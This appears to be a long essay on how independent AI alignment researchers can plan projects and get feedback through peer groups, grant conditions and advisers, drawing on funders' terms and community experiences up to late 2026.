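| 5–8 | Test it on 400 sentences about four new subjects | **End of week 8:** at 70% or more, try a second model. Below 60%, start writing up the negative result. In between, spend one week on the likeliest fault, retest once and then write up whatever comes out |
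| 9–10 | Whatever the second rule requires | None |
| 11–12 | Write and publish the post | None |

Guessing would get about half the sentences right. With 400 independent test sentences, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a guesser would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. A score of 58% would probably be better than chance, but the project would still end under the rule because a detector that weak would be of little use. The 70% threshold is also a judgement about usefulness, and the experienced reader can challenge it in week 1, when it is still easy to change.

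The rule for scores between 60% and 70% allows one more attempt and then closes the question, which the contractor's plan did not do. A researcher who wants to override the rule in week 9 should at least write down what they have learned since week 1 that justifies doing so.

The plan does not protect against a mistake the researcher did not foresee. Suppose the program that generated the sentences put the word "not" into most of the false ones and few of the true ones. A classifier that had only learned to recognise "not" would pass at both dates, because the sentences about new subjects came from the same program. Someone else reading twenty of the sentences might spot the problem in a few minutes.

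### A two-month trial

One researcher used a grant from the LTFF to spend two months finding out whether they would enjoy independent work and be good at it, which research areas looked most promising, and whether they could contribute anything. They picked an open problem in each of several areas of alignment, worked on each problem for about a week or two, and tracked how hopeful they felt and how much progress they seemed to be making.

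They loved the freedom to work every day on whatever seemed most interesting or important. But they found it hard to choose a problem, to know when to change direction, and to decide whether to start something new or finish something old. They had to judge for themselves whether they had done enough for the day and whether they could take a day off. They felt guilty about taking days off and worried about wasting the funder's money. They also found it hard to fight procrastination alone.

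The researcher worked at home for the first month and in a local office used by people in the effective altruism movement for the second. The researcher says the office helped a lot because colleagues made them take breaks, listened when they were stuck and gave quick feedback. They also had a month's experience by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

The trial resembles Möhn's changes of topic, but here the changes were deliberate and took at most a couple of weeks each. Its weakness is that judging problems by feelings of hope and progress after ten days favours those that are easy to start, and the researcher did find it easier than expected to begin contributing. A problem that takes a month to understand would have scored badly. Two months of this can show whether someone likes working independently, but much less about whether they can finish a long project, which is where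 Hobbhahn expects things to go wrong.

The researcher also found that writing and running code took less time than expected, while deciding what to do next and writing up results took much more. In retrospect, they would have spent less time at the computer and more with pen and paper. Their experience is a good reason to reserve the last weeks of any plan for writing.

Time tracking, which Möhn also used, can reveal such misjudgements sooner if researchers record their hours by activity as they work. Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. When Hyndman and Bisin asked participants afterwards how many minutes they had spent on each text, 142 of the 147 answers ended in a 0 or a 5. But a record of hours is little evidence of whether they were well spent. Participants who reported spending more time on a text did find more errors in it, as one would expect in proofreading, but the MIRI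 contractor's log for the autumn would have shown weeks of diligent note-taking without showing whether the notes were useful.

After the first month, the researcher knew they wanted to continue and applied for another grant, but did not get it. They signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent while waiting to hear about other applications. They advise others to have a flexible source of income ready, which is one of the few ways a person can protect their morale without anyone else's help.

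### Loneliness and self-doubt

An organiser who supports people entering AI safety in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people in technical and governance work for about an hour each. From these interviews, the organiser drew up a list of 15 career barriers and two signs of poor mental health, then used a questionnaire to ask how severe or frequent each one was. Of the 37 respondents who described their career stage, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

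Of the 36 people who answered the question, two thirds said they had often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing their careers, and another two said they always felt that way. And 83% at least sometimes had negative emotions such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure.

The survey does not separate independent researchers from other respondents. The 17 people with AI safety roles may include employees with a manager, and many of the other 20 may have been students or had unrelated jobs. The survey had no comparison group, so the figures can't show that AI safety workers are lonelier than other people their age, or that a supervisor would help. The organiser, who is not a trained social scientist and warns of errors, did not describe how respondents were recruited or how many people declined. People who felt isolated may have been keener to take part. Australia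 and New Zealand are also far from most of the field's employers, and respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as the worst barrier overall, at 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Even so, the answers fit the trial researcher's account and suggest a limit to self-management. Someone can decide in advance to stop work at six o'clock each day, and can schedule holidays before they feel too guilty to take them. Self-doubt is harder to manage this way, because a person who doubts their own judgement will also doubt their own reassurance. Of the barriers they faced, the 21 respondents in technical work rated the lack of a mentor highest, at 3.3, ahead of jobs, money and training.

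## Peer mentoring and accountability groups

A peer group is a set of researchers of similar standing who meet regularly to report progress or discuss each other's work. Members can check that someone did the work they had planned, assess whether it is correct, or work on it together.

On the hypothetical classifier project, a peer who checks progress would ask in week 6 whether the researcher has run the test on new subjects yet. A peer who criticises would read some of the test sentences and notice that most of the false ones contain "not". A peer who works jointly would write half of the sentences, probably in a different style. Checking requires no knowledge of machine learning, and criticism requires some. Joint work requires two people who want to answer the same question, which is hard to arrange among people who went independent to pursue their own agendas.

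Accountability check-ins that don't include criticism of the work can keep a researcher on the wrong path. When the founder of the AI Safety Accountability Programme advertised it in 2022, a commenter objected that accountability usually means doing what you promised, even when an outside observer could easily have seen that it was the wrong thing to do. Based on experience with people learning to program, the commenter thought that researchers had more need of early feedback, which they would get only if they shared early drafts.

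### Checking that the work was done

The programme's founder had spent the summer at a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley and wanted an online group to provide a weaker version of the motivation that came from being around other people there. Members were to post a short Slack update about every two weeks, listing what they had read, written, built or applied for. Weekly video calls were optional. If more than about six people joined, the founder planned to divide them into smaller groups for personal check-ins, because people feel less accountable in a large group. The founder mainly had in mind people who did not yet work on AI safety, so most updates would be about building skills.

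The programme ran and attracted enough people for a 14 to 6 vote on whether to stay on Slack. The founder later called it a mostly unsuccessful experiment and said the group was no longer very active. Members had no shared focus, while more successful Slack groups had a software library or a course in common. The founder also regretted designing the group from the top down. There is no record of when activity declined or whether the members who posted updates got more done.

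Effective Accountability required even less of its participants. *Introducing Effective Accountability* describes free weekly meetings that lasted under an hour and were open to anyone looking for a job or working on a project without a boss. Participants set intentions for the week, looked for partners and celebrated rejections. They could drop in on any meeting, arrive late and say nothing. This format suits someone who is lonely and unsure of their welcome, but it also lets a researcher who has done nothing all week stay away unnoticed. The group had no equivalent of the scientist in Lee's study who follows up when a student misses a meeting. The organisers have since added that the public group is not running, without giving a reason, a date or any results.

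Two other posts invited people to study or write together, but neither records whether anyone met. In *Technical AI Alignment Study Group*, Eric K (2022) looked for a partner to work through MIRI's reading list, partly as a commitment mechanism, and received no public reply. In April 2026, *Join my AI Safety Writing group* offered a two-hour video call every week or fortnight. Members would write in silence for the first hour, then share the results and ask for feedback on specific parts. Writing during the call is a clever form of checking, since members do some of the work then instead of promising to do it later.

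### Experiments on reporting progress

None of these groups measured its effect, but psychologists have tested the mechanism they rely on. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people either to an intervention that prompted them to monitor their progress towards a goal or to a control group. On average, the interventions raised goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.48). If attainment follows a bell curve, the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the control group.

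The true effect may be smaller. Small experiments with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Harkin and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, the estimate fell to 0.19. They think the correction goes too far when experiments differ as much as these did. The 70 experiments with at least 35 people in each group gave an estimate of 0.33.

Effects were larger when other people knew about participants' progress. The average effect was 0.55 when participants monitored their progress in public, for example by weighing themselves at a weight-loss class, and 0.47 when they reported it to someone, for example by sending in their step counts. It was only 0.19 for private monitoring. This is a good reason to prefer a group to a private log, although the evidence for this comparison is weaker than for the main result. Each experiment randomly assigned who monitored their progress,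 but public and private monitoring were tested mostly in different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Most of the goals that Harkin and colleagues studied concerned health, such as losing weight or lowering blood pressure. A dieter can check progress on the scales, but a researcher may report steady progress for months on a question that turns out not to matter. Harkin and colleagues also found that monitoring a behaviour, such as snacking, had a large effect on that behaviour (effect size 0.79) but no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Monitoring outcomes changed outcomes (0.62) but did not reliably change behaviour. By analogy, a researcher who reports hours worked to a group should expect to work more hours, but not necessarily to find anything out. The group would do better to ask what the latest test showed.

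Monitoring can even backfire. In one study that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who tracked their sun exposure with a meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one. A researcher whose weekly report shows good progress may likewise feel entitled to put off the difficult part of the work.

### Explaining the work to each other

Möhn tried to combine accountability with criticism during the last project of his four years in alignment. In *Looking for remote writing partners (for AI alignment research)*, he asked for one to three junior researchers to join a weekly video call lasting 15 minutes per participant, or an hour for a full group of four. Members would review each other's outlines and drafts, raise questions and keep each other disciplined. He had no experience of such groups and set no entry requirements, but proposed to stop if differences in knowledge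 caused trouble.

He took the idea from *The Craft of Research*, a handbook by Booth and colleagues, who recommend groups of four or five. Each member begins by stating in one sentence what they are working on, what they want to find out and what that would help others to understand. Booth and colleagues believe the main benefit for most writers is discipline, because it is easier to keep to a schedule when you have to report to others. They cite no study of writing groups to support this advice. The experiments on monitoring make it plausible that reporting helps people keep a schedule, but they don't test whether a group improves the writing.

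The writing group lasted from October 2019 until some time in 2020, according to the timeline in *I'm leaving AI alignment*. It had four members at one point and later two. When Möhn advertised the vacant places, he said that the meetings were useful for some people and not for others. By then the members mostly explained parts of their research to each other. One studied Turner's theories of power-seeking and of how to limit an AI system's impact, and the other studied Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems with help from their own earlier versions. Möhn valued the questions he was asked because they exposed holes in his understanding, which he preferred to discover among friends rather than in public.

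A group like this protects well against private vocabulary, because every member has to make sense to a listener each week. The group did less to help Möhn judge whether his project was worth doing. When he left the field in March 2020, about five months after the group began, he wrote that research always left him doubting whether his work was useful, and that he would need more feedback to resolve the doubt. His peers were also junior, and could more easily tell him that an explanation was unclear than that he had chosen the wrong project.

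*Join a Learning by Writing group* proposed a shorter commitment of about an hour a week for four weeks. Each member would choose a question, form a hypothesis early and revise it in writing, following an approach by Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI. The organiser hoped this would stop people from gathering information without making progress, as the MIRI contractor had done for a whole autumn. The four-week limit also gives everyone a natural point to leave. The organiser was still unsure of the format, and there is no record of how it went.

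Researchers with colleagues also get incidental feedback, from a question over lunch or an overheard conversation. AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field, tried to replace some of this online. It held regular discussion days from September 2020 to March 2021 and a six-day online "unconference" in April. In comments on the charity's *Past events* page, one participant had learnt about another researcher's project, another had had a very productive conversation, and a newcomer had gained confidence after getting good feedback on some ideas. The organisers chose which comments to publish, and the newcomer's good feedback means little unless the listeners would have said so if the ideas were bad. The comments are better evidence that the events introduced people to each other and raised morale than that anyone corrected a mistake.

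### MIRI's guide for local groups

The most detailed design comes from MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, published in 2019 for MIRIx, a programme that reimbursed local research groups' expenses. MIRI advises a founder to try doing research with one or two other people before inviting three to six more. At the first large meeting, the group elects a president, who can set the agenda and settle disagreements. Members then list questions that confuse them, split into smaller groups to discuss one for 45 minutes, and report back. MIRI wants fewer than half of all meetings to centre on existing papers, and ideally fewer than a third.

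MIRI thinks mostly two people should be talking at any moment in a group discussion. A "transmitter" tries to convey an idea, and a "receiver" restates it in different words, writes it down as formally as possible and asks questions to distinguish between two interpretations. The receiver should look for fatal flaws only once the idea is clear, because early criticism can suppress a half-formed thought that might have proved useful. Anyone else present watches for misunderstandings and speaks less than 10% of the time. A group that followed these rules would get plenty of criticism, but if the flaw lay in the choice of problem, the criticism would come later than Hobbhahn would want.

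MIRI also wants groups to distinguish clearly between attending a meeting and being a member. It suggests conditions such as coming to at least half of the meetings, and a named person who can turn people away without explaining why. It reasons that one unsuitable member can wreck a group whose organiser is too shy to act. Effective Accountability, by contrast, lets anyone join. MIRI calls its models of group dynamics half-baked and asks readers to treat them as true in spirit but false in detail.

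Michaël Trazzi, who organised an AI safety meetup in Paris, found that something close to this format worked better than discussing papers. In January 2019 he held a session on how to train AI systems from human preferences, and none of the participants could explain the basics of reinforcement learning. He changed the format and asked what they would do if they were the only alignment researcher left on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. This excited everybody, and one participant started doing mathematics on the board. Trazzi's account shows that the participants were enthusiastic, but not whether the mathematics produced useful results.

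When MIRI announced the guide, one MIRIx group was starting in Irvine, another was restarting in Seattle and a third was recruiting in Vancouver. MIRI lists 15 groups in all, including one that Möhn ran in Kagoshima, but the list doesn't include their dates, attendance or research results. MIRI had funded the groups partly to find people to invite to its own workshops or hire, so a group could have served MIRI's purpose without producing any research. MIRI discontinued the programme in 2024, but the guide is still available from the AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page for anyone who wants to start a group.

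### Working together more closely

A LessWrong post proposes helping alignment researchers to form "challenge groups", which would be far more intensive. The idea comes from MrBeast, now one of the world's most popular video makers, who described talking with four other small YouTubers almost every day for a thousand days about what makes a good video. By his account, each had between 10,000 and 20,000 subscribers when they met, and all of them passed a million within a month of each other. The post suggests starting within a narrow field so that members would suit each other, though its author did not know how common such groups already were among researchers. The proposal remained a sketch, and no alignment group had come out of it.

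The example is weak evidence, because people don't hear about groups of five YouTubers who talked for a thousand days and stayed unknown. Video makers also see within days how many people watched, so a group can test its theories hundreds of times in a few years. Alignment researchers have no such measure, so five of them talking all day could settle on a mistaken idea as quickly as on a good one.

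One team at MIRI came close to this intensity. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalls joining two other researchers, and later three more, to study a hypothesised point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. Nate Soares of MIRI mentored them loosely, talking to them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. For most of the project, they dropped each problem after a few days to a few months because they decided it was intractable or not what they really wanted. Kwa found the process frustrating and was underwhelmed by what they produced.

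The team could drop a bad problem after a few days, which many lone researchers fail to do, so it may have been good at criticism and still had little to publish. The problem was also unusually hard. Even so, several capable people in constant contact did not find a tractable question.

PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has had a better experience with people who pursue separate projects. Its *Retrospective* on 2023 reports that letting some fellows work without a mentor essentially worked well. These fellows still met the others at two retreats of four or five days, and the organisers occasionally met them and commented on unfinished reports. But PIBBSS gave this freedom only to fellows who had already shown that they could work independently, so their success may be due to who was selected rather than the support they received.

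### Who keeps a group going

Peer groups have no manager by design, but somebody still has to schedule the calls and welcome new members. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an organiser recalls being busy and stressed, feeling unsuited to the job, and taking it on because nobody else seemed willing. The organiser believes this made the work less enjoyable for the rest of the team too.

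Paying an organiser doesn't remove the dependence. AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. JJ, who ran it, said in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that burnout also contributed to the closure. Even if a donor had covered all costs until the next round of fundraising, JJ would not have wanted to be in charge of the organisation at that point.

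Organisers also tend to overestimate how many people will turn up. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, 298 people signed up for an open online programme and about 15 took part. The programme started two weeks late, partly because the organiser promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and then could not delegate the work as planned. An independent researcher who needs company during a twelve-month grant should probably start with two or three people who have already kept an appointment. The group should also agree on who will take over the scheduling if the organiser gets tired of it.

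### Shared blind spots

Peers are likely to have read the same posts, taken the same courses and absorbed the same assumptions. Several of the AI safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the movement had been too insular and had not done enough independent thinking, though there was no consensus about its mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that writing papers takes time, which discourages safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Researchers who don't write papers also miss out on review from outside the field, and have only like-minded colleagues to rely on for feedback.

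Peer reviewers with the same training can miss the same errors, which limits how much a group can catch. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of three readers would notice 40% of the errors in a colleague's draft. If they notice errors independently, together they will notice 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Now suppose that half of all errors follow from an assumption the three readers share, so none of them can see those errors, and that each independently notices 80% of the rest. Each reader still notices 40% overall, but together they notice only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or just under 50%. Adding more readers who share the assumption could not raise the figure above 50%.

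If someone from another field who notices 40% of both kinds of error replaces one of the three, the group will notice about 69% of all errors. With an outsider who notices only 10%, the figure would still be 53%. But the outsider will also raise objections that turn out to be wrong, and the group will have to spend time working out which ones to heed.

For the classifier project, a linguist might spot the problem with "not". A statistician might ask whether 400 sentences from the same program count as 400 independent tests, and so whether the margin of error is too small. Another machine learning researcher might be more likely to suggest a better classifier, which would fix neither problem.

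Groups work less well when members differ in how much they know than when they differ in training. The organisers of an open AI safety reading group in Cambridge found that keen newcomers drifted away because they lacked the context to follow the discussion, while the members who knew most learned little from it. The organisers then switched to a structured curriculum. A linguist who joined the classifier group would need some introduction to language models, or the others would spend each meeting explaining the basics.

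People within the field can also help each other past a shared assumption. Pope, an alignment researcher himself, changed Turner's mind about reward by persistently challenging him. MIRI's guide includes a role for such challenges, a mischievous Socrates who questions the basics and defends absurd positions. But persistence takes time, and at 15 minutes per participant, a member of Möhn's group who attended every week would have had about 13 hours a year to discuss their own work.

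## Remote advisers and the conditions attached to grants

Grantees rely on their funder for living expenses, so the funder can require regular reports or conversations with someone more experienced. Nobody else in the researcher's working life can insist on these. A peer group can't, for example, because a member who stops coming loses only company. Funders differ greatly in how much they require, and several that pay individuals changed their terms in 2026.

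### Who funds individuals in late 2026

Most of the money for AI safety is out of an individual's reach. Manifund, which also makes grants, reports in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026 but usually finds grantees through its own research. Individuals can apply under its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, but that programme mainly funds training, events and resources rather than research. Macroscopic, another large foundation, does not respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety money. A $5 million fund that the company Mercor announced in September pays only institutions.

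The LTFF used to fill this gap. In 2020 it funded 34 of 211 applications (16%), for a total of about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 (30%), for about $9.1 million. For 2025, Manifund finds only 20 grants in the fund's public database, worth $1.2 million, though the LTFF also made some grants without reporting them publicly.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead says it is closing partly because other grantmakers now run large programmes of the same kind and its managers have other valuable things to do. The lead also blames legal difficulties. Grants to individuals were among those that created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and the lead had begun to rule out some grants because the charity would find them hard to handle.

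The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and accepts applications year-round. It had published no grants of its own by 1 November, so outsiders can't yet tell how many independent researchers it will support. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, took over Coefficient's grants for career changers on 4 September. The other options below include a fund that a German investor launched in September and Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors share evaluators. Most of these figures come from Manifund.

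| Funder | Size of grant | How to apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 45-minute form, then an interview for some | About two weeks |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | 15-minute form | About five days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | Form | Six to eight weeks, currently longer |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Public proposal | Sometimes days |
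| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Not published | Proposal of one to three pages and a CV | First reply within 21 days |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies | Form, considered in rounds | About two months in the first round |

When the new platform grantmaking.ai gave away its first $1 million, 581 projects applied and 33 received money. A fund for research on AI systems that accept correction (corrigibility) chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Applicants facing such odds will agree to almost any condition, so funders have to work out for themselves which conditions help.

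### Checking before the money and after it

Until September, career changers could apply for a grant from Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* with a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. Grantees had to report other income they received during the grant. The list of application materials did not mention an adviser or milestones, so the programme did most of its checking before it paid.

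Coefficient's published success stories suggest that the recipients got their supervision from institutions instead. All four people profiled had an institution to work in for at least part of the grant. One used the grant for a master's degree in London. Another had planned to work through introductory projects alone but dropped the plan when a biosecurity organisation offered an internship. A third combined self-study with part-time work at two organisations while finishing a degree, and the fourth spent six months at each of two research institutes. Coefficient chose whom to profile, so these cases can't show how its other grantees fared, but they give little support to the idea that money and a plan are enough on their own.

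BlueDot Impact asks for much more once the work has begun. Under its *Career Transition Grants*, grantees work full time and send a brief weekly update on what they produced, what evidence they gathered, how their thinking changed and their progress against milestones. They also talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot to decide together whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. A short final report covers what the grantee learned and will do next. BlueDot had earlier promised a structured conversation only once every three months, and warned applicants against proposing "six months alone with a laptop".

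This is the closest any of these funders comes to supervision. The weekly update provides accountability and requires the researcher to report evidence as well as effort. The evidence matters because monitoring a behaviour did not reliably change outcomes in the experiments that Harkin and colleagues reviewed. A conversation in October could also have reduced the time the MIRI contractor lost that autumn.

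Errors are harder to correct this way. Suppose the researcher testing a classifier for false statements had a BlueDot grant and used the twelve-week plan's two decision dates as milestones. The classifier scores 85% in week 4 and 74% in week 8, and both updates look excellent. The contact would have to open the file to see that most of the false sentences contain "not", and the grant terms don't require anyone to do so. BlueDot may introduce grantees to people with relevant expertise "where useful and where we can help", which is sensible, but the grantee still has to realise that they need an expert.

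The contact's two roles also conflict. It is harder to tell someone that the plan is failing when that person helps decide whether it continues. A grantee with three months of funding left may prefer to report that a reduced project is on schedule. MATS gives the two roles to different people because of this conflict.

BlueDot's terms also exclude some people who work alone. Under the full-time rule, a parent with fifteen hours a week or a doctoral student with a side project would have to ask for a smaller rapid grant. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India. A grantee who finds a full-time job must return the unspent money. This is fair to other applicants but makes the grant less suitable for someone who wants to continue a project alongside a new job.

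### Milestones, reports and renewal

Milestones are most useful when a funder holds the researcher to a date but not to a result. Applicants write them when they know least about the project, and BlueDot says it expects plans to change. A researcher can keep a promise to test the classifier on new subjects by week 8 despite almost any surprise, whereas a promise to submit a paper by then gives them a reason to keep whatever can be written up in time. Withholding money after a missed date could do harm, as strict weekly minimums did in the study by Burger and colleagues. Nobody has tested this on research grants, but a review after a missed milestone would take little effort and avoid the risk.

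Reports can be much less demanding than BlueDot's and still have some effect. An established alignment researcher funded by donations through Manifund published an account of 2025 in January 2026, and said he did so mainly because Manifund had nudged him for an update. He had led a project with four junior researchers, two of whom became co-authors of a paper, and had written a post every day in November. He had also recorded most of the project's weekly meetings to publish as an explanation of his research, but he disliked listening to himself and had put off the editing. Two videos were online when the update appeared, and he said more were coming soon.

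The nudge produced a public record that showed donors considering his request for 2027 what he had and hadn't finished. It may also have hurried the videos along, although he doesn't say so. But the record came too late to affect the year it described, and a researcher writing his own report chooses which shortcomings to mention. He called one of his papers an incremental improvement on the last, which is more candid than many reports, but a funder can't count on candour from people asking for more money. His own weekly meetings with junior researchers probably did more to keep the work moving than a yearly request could.

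A report matters more when renewal depends on results. Short grants let a funder see some work before paying for the rest. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), two Manifund regrantors, experts who each give away a budget as they see fit, backed Joseph Bloom in 2023. He had already worked independently for six months, so they could look at what he had done, and $25,000 paid for six more. But a researcher whose money runs out every six months will spend part of each grant applying for the next, and has good reason to choose questions that yield something to show by month five.

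Prizes for finished work go further in the same direction. The corrigibility fund has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research, besides its ordinary grants. Winners learn that a competent judge valued their result, and the funder doesn't have to forecast what a project will achieve. But a prize can't fund the months before the result exists, and a researcher who took a wrong turn in the second month gets no feedback from it until the work is over, if then.

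Funders also judge researchers on matters besides their research. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises two wealthy donors, withdrew a grant recommendation to Wentworth, whose account of independent research has informed many newcomers. The fund said it had found public statements by him "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that the donors would not pay the remainder. An earlier grant had already been paid. A person living on recommended grants may have neither the contract nor the notice period that an employee who lost a manager's confidence would normally have.

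Some funders set conditions on where and how the research happens. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, whose last call closed on 31 October, gave priority to projects whose members wanted to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and required them to release their work as open source. Working at a hub gives researchers colleagues nearby, and open-source release lets strangers check the work, but neither condition requires anyone to check it.

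### How much attention a funder has to give

The LTFF's last years show how little time fund managers may have for grantees after deciding on applications. When the fund's chair stepped down in 2023, its managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. Since January 2022, the median applicant had waited 29 days for an answer, and a few had waited much longer. Usually one manager assessed each application, with the chair as a second reader. Discussion among the managers had dwindled, and the chair felt that a lively forum had become a "solitary grantmaking machine".

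If the LTFF had offered the recipients of its 263 grants the half-hour a week that a MATS mentor gives by default, the calls would have taken more than 130 hours a week, or all the working time of at least 13 managers at ten hours a week each. Many of those grants went to organisations or events that didn't need such calls, but even a quarter of that load would have been impossible for a fund that struggled to reply on time. The chair took a fair share of the blame for the delays, and thought that part-time managers found it hard to keep reliable hours without a boss, a situation similar to that of the researchers they funded.

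A full-time team could be more available, as the chair and at least one former manager hoped, and the Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head. But the LTFF's last lead argues in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work and rarely form deep views of an area without years of earlier experience. The LTFF therefore relied on people who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations. If the lead is right, the people able to correct a grantee's research lack the time to do it, and would gradually lose that ability if they became full-time grantmakers.

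Regranting is one way around this. A regrantor with a few grantees can give them advice as well as money, which an officer responsible for hundreds of grants can't do. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records 331 grants by 22 regrantors since the programme began, or about 15 each over some three years. One of them is Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* praises him for finding grants through his mentoring and connections. A funder who finds grants this way already knows the researcher's work and is able to criticise it. But regrantors aren't obliged to keep talking to their grantees, and most have demanding jobs.

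A few funders now offer advice as part of the award. ILIAD, which supports research on the theory of alignment, including by individuals outside universities, can provide feedback, introductions to collaborators and help with a research plan, according to Manifund. The Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute set up, gives most projects between £50,000 and £1 million. Projects may also get expert guidance, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The advice is not guaranteed in either case, and an offer of feedback is most useful to people who know when to ask for it.

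### What an adviser's name guarantees

A funder that can't advise grantees itself could require each applicant to name someone who will. BlueDot and EA Funds don't list this among their requirements. Such a requirement would show that an experienced person has at least heard of the project, and it would give the funder someone to contact if the grantee stopped responding.

Funders learn little from an adviser's name on a form about how much time the adviser will spend with the researcher. A MATS mentor who meets a researcher for half an hour a week would spend 26 hours over a year. Soares was also called a mentor, and his schedule with Kwa's team at MIRI, about four hours a day in every sixth week, comes to more than 170 hours a year if those were five-day weeks. Someone who agrees to be "available for questions" might spend two hours a year with the researcher and would meet the same requirement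 on the form. Tadepalli had a formal duty to Turner and still left him largely free to choose his own direction.

The adviser also has to see the right things at the right time. For the classifier project, a funder could ask the adviser to confirm three tasks in writing: reading the plan before week 2, looking through a sample of the test sentences before week 5, and reading the draft before publication. These tasks might take five hours in total and would probably have caught the problem with "not", which a monthly chat about progress might have missed. The request would also help the funder learn which advisers named on its applications intend to help, since someone who won't agree to five hours of specific tasks is unlikely to give more time under a vague commitment.

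One-off advising calls take even less of an adviser's time. AI Safety Support offered them to people interested in AI safety, as did Arkose, which worked mainly with people already experienced in machine learning. Both organisations have since closed. An adviser could give 26 people an hour each in the time that one MATS fellow takes up in a year. A single hour suits questions the adviser can already answer, such as whether someone has tried an idea before or which group might want a collaborator. It might even have helped Möhn in 2016, if the adviser had asked about his background before discussing his project and noticed that he had never studied machine learning properly.

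A single call is much less likely to reveal that a project has shrunk or that a researcher keeps changing topic, because nobody can see a trend in one conversation. What a call reveals also depends on what the caller thinks to mention and what the adviser knows. None of the experts the outsider to AI governance consulted could warn that the effort was wasted. People often leave such calls encouraged, but to learn whether the calls help, a funder would have to find out later which plans had changed.

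### Whether funders should require an adviser

The argument for requiring an adviser is that one could catch an overambitious plan early. Such a plan can look plausible enough to pass a funder, as Hobbhahn noted, and fail eight months later. An adviser in the same area could narrow it in an afternoon. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* puts its career transition grants at $5.3 million across 84 awards, or about $63,000 each. Paying an adviser $200 an hour for half an hour a week would add $5,200 a year, or roughly 8% of an average grant. A grantee who avoided one wasted month would save about as much.

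Senior people's time is scarcer than the money to pay for it. Half an hour a week with each of BlueDot's 84 grantees would take nearly 2,200 hours a year, more than one full-time job, not counting time spent reading drafts. The LTFF had trouble recruiting managers in technical alignment because suitable people wanted to focus on their own research, and its chair was not convinced that they were wrong, since advising a grantee takes time from work that may matter more. This is a strong objection to requiring a famous adviser but a weaker one to requiring a competent reader. Pope was Turner's peer when he changed Turner's mind, and noticing the word "not" in a list of sentences depends more on being careful than on being eminent.

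A requirement would also exclude people with no contacts, who are often the ones who most need an adviser. Möhn, in Kagoshima, was one of them. FAR.AI's *Programs* describes grants that depend on connections. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, funds academics and independent researchers from $12 million that Coefficient provided. It considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more, but it plans to open public calls. The four current grants on its site all went to people at universities. Four grants are too few to prove that nomination kept independent researchers out, and FAR.AI may have wanted those projects anyway, but academics regularly meet possible nominators at conferences.

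The LTFF faced a similar complaint even with open applications. One former manager, who had left for lack of time, did not return because they were sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision. The LTFF's last lead wanted the new fund to keep letting people apply without an introduction, and EA Funds expects many of its best grants to be for projects it would never have thought to ask for. Requiring applicants to name an adviser would, in effect, require an introduction again.

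The remaining worry is that an adviser who has to endorse a plan will prefer one they understand, and Benson-Tilsen argues that the most important problems in alignment are hard for outsiders to understand. A researcher with an unusual idea might then present it as a small extension of the adviser's work, and within six months the project might become just that. Funders can reduce this risk by requiring only one person's support. On Manifund, a single regrantor can approve a project that the other regrantors dislike. On Lightcone Commons, each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportion, and Benson-Tilsen is one of the fifteen evaluators. These arrangements protect the researcher's choice of problem when the grant is made, but the researcher still needs someone to criticize the idea afterwards.

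All three objections are much weaker if the funder finds the adviser after making the award. The applicant then needs no contacts, the adviser has no say in which topic gets funded, and the funder can match people by what they know and pay for specified tasks. The adviser should tell the funder only that the meetings took place, so that the grantee can admit to being stuck. Advisers will still be short of time, so they should go first to grantees who have no colleagues, since a grantee at a research institute already has people to ask.

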